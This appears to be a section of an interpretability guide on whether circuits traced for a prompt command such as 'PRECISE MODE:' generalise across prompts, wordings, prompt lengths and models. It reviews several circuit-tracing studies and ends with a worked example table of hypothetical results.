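The frozen circuit accounts for the command on a new set of prompts if resetting the circuit to its values under "ANSWER THE QUESTION:" removes at least half of the command's advantage, and at least three times as much as resetting matched controls does. A circuit traced afresh on the new prompts counts as the same circuit if its overlap with the original is closer to the overlap between circuits traced on two halves of the original data than to the original's overlap with a circuit for "CHEERFUL MODE:".

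The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but the experimenter has to choose them before seeing the results.

### The "during" test

Attribution graphs can be hard to compare across prompts because their features are often narrow. In the "during" test described earlier, Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve prompts. Larger transcoders reconstruct the model better, but their features tend to be even narrower, which makes the graphs harder to compare.

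Merging the features into a "say during" supernode makes the graphs look alike, but the supernode contains different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises. An experimenter who merges features by hand, one prompt at a time, can easily make two graphs match. It would be safer to group the features once, by label and without seeing the graphs, and then apply the same groups to every prompt.

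Another approach is to read the weights between transcoder features, which are the same for every prompt. This worked for addition, where features for "a number ending in 5" receive input from the features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. It mostly failed elsewhere, because many features that are never active together have large weights between them, and because the weights leave out connections that run through attention heads.

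### One task, several circuits

Zhang and Nanda's sentence about John giving Mary a book is an example of the *indirect-object task*, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt of this kind.

Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly promote the right answer and works out why each head attends where it does. It splits a head's attention score into pairs of directions, which come from a standard decomposition of the head's QK matrix:

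score(t, s) = sum over k of [ (x(t) · u_k) · σ_k · (v_k · x(s)) ]

Here u_k is a direction the head reads at the attending position t, v_k is the matching direction at position s, and σ_k is the strength of the pair. When an earlier component writes along one of these directions, its contribution is a candidate *signal*. The method removes the most influential signals one by one until the head's attention to the token at s drops below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process on the heads that wrote them.

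ACC++ needs no transcoder and no second prompt. It uses attention weights after the softmax, so it accounts for rival tokens, which Kamath and colleagues had to inspect by hand. It doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so the circuits it finds are incomplete.

Franco and colleagues used 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and traced the circuits for the prompts that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two distinct clusters, one for each order of names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that depended on the wording.

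One attention head in GPT-2 small copies the right name in both clusters, but very different signals direct its attention in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the head attends to that mark. When the recipient's name comes first, the mark can't be used to identify it, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure. These descriptions of the signals are tentative, because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that fitted better than chance, but the finding that the signals differ doesn't depend on them.

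In mGPT, a multilingual model, the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task also used many of the same components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. Spanish and Portuguese circuits were the hardest to separate. Circuits differed more between more distantly related languages (a correlation of 0.88), though four languages give only six pairs to compare. The antonym graphs likewise contained some features shared across languages and others tied to one language.

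These results are a problem for circuits averaged over many prompts. Suppose half of the prompts rely on heads P and Q and the other half on R and S. A circuit made of every head used in at least half of the prompts contains all four, although no prompt uses more than two. With a 60% threshold, the circuit contains none of them. Averaging can also hide differences in a head that every prompt uses, such as the name-copying head in GPT-2 small. It's better to trace the prompts one at a time, cluster the circuits, and average only within each cluster.

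### Overlap and transfer can disagree

How much circuits vary depends partly on the measure. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs in sentences built from different templates. The templates fell into two groups, with almost no overlap between the circuits of one group and those of the other.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a much more general circuit for the same kind of agreement. Activations taken from one template controlled the verb in another template about as well as activations from the same template did, and the circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs. But inserting an adverb before the verb broke this pattern, and activations from the simplest template didn't work in the other templates, although activations from those templates worked in the simplest one.

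These findings can both be true, since one concerns which parts two circuits share and the other concerns whether activations from one prompt work in another. *Query Circuits* (2025) suggests that a small common core can carry a mechanism across prompts while most of the surrounding edges change. For one indirect-object question, it compared circuits found with the help of paraphrases with a circuit averaged over 1,000 questions. When each circuit was limited to 500 edges, 66 edges appeared in all of them.

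Representations may be even more stable across wordings. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) modelled how Llama3-8B-Instruct's activations change when the prompt asks about a story's emotion instead of its topic. In most layers, the change was largely the same for three rewordings of the emotion question. So if "PRECISE MODE:" and "Answer accurately:" shift the activations in the same way, that is only weak evidence that they use the same circuit.

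### Attention patterns and causes

When a circuit is known in one model, it's tempting to look for heads with the same attention patterns in another. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this shortcut on three models that each use about a billion parameters per token, and on four tasks. Xu chose heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. On the indirect-object task, the changes in percentage points were:

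| Heads that attend to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| The recipient's name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| The giver's name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models ranked the recipient above the giver on nearly every prompt, but a different kind of head mattered most in each. In Pythia, the heads that attend to the recipient's name look exactly like heads that copy the answer, yet accuracy rose when Xu removed them. Xu suggests that they read an answer that earlier layers have computed.

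In a more extreme case, Xu used prompts that say where two people live and then ask about one of them, and picked the five Pythia heads that attended most to the correct city. Removing these heads raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of any text, and their attention to the city seems secondary. A head that attends strongly to "PRECISE MODE:" could likewise have no effect on the answer, or even make it worse.

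The measured effect of removing heads also depends on the metric. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the giver left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the recipient's lead in logits from 3.95 to 0.95.

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same main type of head "at the same effect size". That is a weak test of difference, because effect sizes almost never match exactly, and previous-token heads were the main type in three of the four tasks in OLMoE. The comparison within the indirect-object task is more convincing. But Xu had only one training run of each model, and runs that differ only in random seed can end up with different circuits, so the differences may not come from architecture or training data. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small fails the indirect-object task, which is surprising because the circuit was originally found in that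 model. Xu's prompts or scoring may differ from the original study's in some way that matters.

### A circuit that held across models but not across lengths

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides the most detailed test of how far a circuit extends. The prompts list sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. In the middle layers, some attention heads write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at the position of its label. In later layers, *reader heads* attend from the end of the prompt to labels whose class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels.

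Gao and Gao predicted how much attention m a reader head gives to the matching labels:

m = n·e^L / ( n·e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S )

N is the number of labels in the prompt and n is the number that match. L is the head's attention score for a matching label, S is its score for the first token (where these heads put attention they don't otherwise use), and R covers all other tokens. They fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve examples and two to six classes. The formula then matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B.

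They next applied the same constants to other prompts. With one example per class, the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. With eighteen examples, the errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, above the limit of 0.07 they had set in advance for these prompts. The formula predicted too much attention for over 90% of the heads.

The reason is visible in one head, which gave the matching labels 0.18 of its attention when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine. If each label's weight had stayed the same, going from six labels to nine would have multiplied the odds, 0.18 / 0.82, by 1.5 and raised the share to as much as 0.25. Instead, the head seems to divide a fixed amount of attention among all the matching labels. The formula fitted well at twelve examples because its constants had absorbed this effect.

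The failure concerns the formula and doesn't show that longer prompts use another circuit. But it clearly matters for commands, because people often put them at the top of long conversations. An experimenter who has measured how strongly heads attend to "PRECISE MODE:" when it precedes a one-sentence question can't calculate from that how strongly they will attend to it 2,000 tokens later, and has to measure it there.

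The circuit replicated better across models. Gao and Gao counted a step as replicated if the same intervention had an effect in the same direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and the matched control showed no effect. The size of the effect and the heads involved could differ. By this standard, the main steps replicated in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen, two heads carried 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class, while in the other two models this effect was spread over many heads. When no label in the prompt occurred twice, Qwen answered with one of the labels on only 10% of prompts and Llama on 67%.

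The circuit also carried over to another version of the model. Gao and Gao identified 189 heads in the base version of Qwen3-4B and tested the same heads in the instruction-tuned version. With ordinary words as labels, these heads alone preserved 79% of the part of the model's preference that followed the examples, while a random set preserved none. But further training can weaken a mechanism, as it did for the empty reasoning block in Qwen3-8B, so each new version needs its own test. Gao and Gao exclude instruction following from their account, and instructions and examples introduce a task through mostly different heads, so their circuit provides little direct evidence about commands.

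### Mechanisms that depend on size

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" should follow. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, features for "accountant" are active before the article and promote "an". This model correctly produced "an" more than 80% of the time, while the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always produced "a".

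The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were in between. When they failed, far fewer of these planning features were active, and setting the active ones to five times their normal strength made the models much better at choosing "an". Boosting random features didn't help. These models therefore had part of the mechanism, but it was often too weakly active.

Planning further ahead didn't generalize across model families. Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyming word before writing the line that leads up to it, but even the larger Qwen3 models seldom did this. A study of Haiku alone might have led someone to describe this kind of planning as a general property of capable language models.

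A model's size can also affect its answers, even when the same parts are present. Gao and Gao found reader heads in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When they swapped meaningful labels, so that sentences about animals had the label "food", the smallest model did not clearly favor either label. The largest favored the label consistent with the examples by a factor of almost three. Experimenters should check that a command still changes the answers in a model of another size before looking for its circuit there.

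### Reporting the result

For "PRECISE MODE:", the experimenter could now test the frozen circuit on four new sets of prompts. Each set should be large, say 20,000 questions, because a difference of 30 errors in 2,000 was not far enough above chance variation to divide into parts. Suppose that the results are as follows:

| Test set | Errors avoided, compared with the neutral instruction | Lost by resetting the circuit | Lost by resetting controls | Overlap with the original circuit |
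|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions about capitals | 310 | 190 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Capitals, with "Answer accurately:" | 260 | 150 | 30 | 0.64 |
| Capitals, with 2,000 tokens after the command | 160 | 95 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Dates | 290 | 50 | 35 | 0.41 |

Suppose also that two halves of the original data give an overlap of 0.72, and that the circuit for "CHEERFUL MODE:" gives 0.40. By the rule above, the circuit passes on the three sets about capitals and fails on dates, although the command helps with dates nearly as much. The experimenter can say that in this release, requests for accuracy improve answers about capital cities partly through this circuit. The claim "PRECISE MODE: activates the circuit" would be wrong, because the command works in some other way on dates and a paraphrase uses the same circuit.

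A reader learns more from a table like this than from the graph for "Canberra". If the experimenter also publishes a graph, it should come from a typical prompt in a named cluster, and the experimenter should report how many prompts are in that cluster and in the others.

Researchers also can't assume that the result from an open model holds in a commercial one whose activations nobody has examined. The models in Xu's study were about the same size and had the same ability, yet they relied on different heads. A commercial model may also differ from an open one in size, training and hidden system prompt. Users can test whether "PRECISE MODE:" reduces errors in the commercial model, but a reduction would be evidence only about its behaviour. Companies can examine their own models, but their results also apply only to the releases they examined. Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example,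 don't show how later Claude models work.
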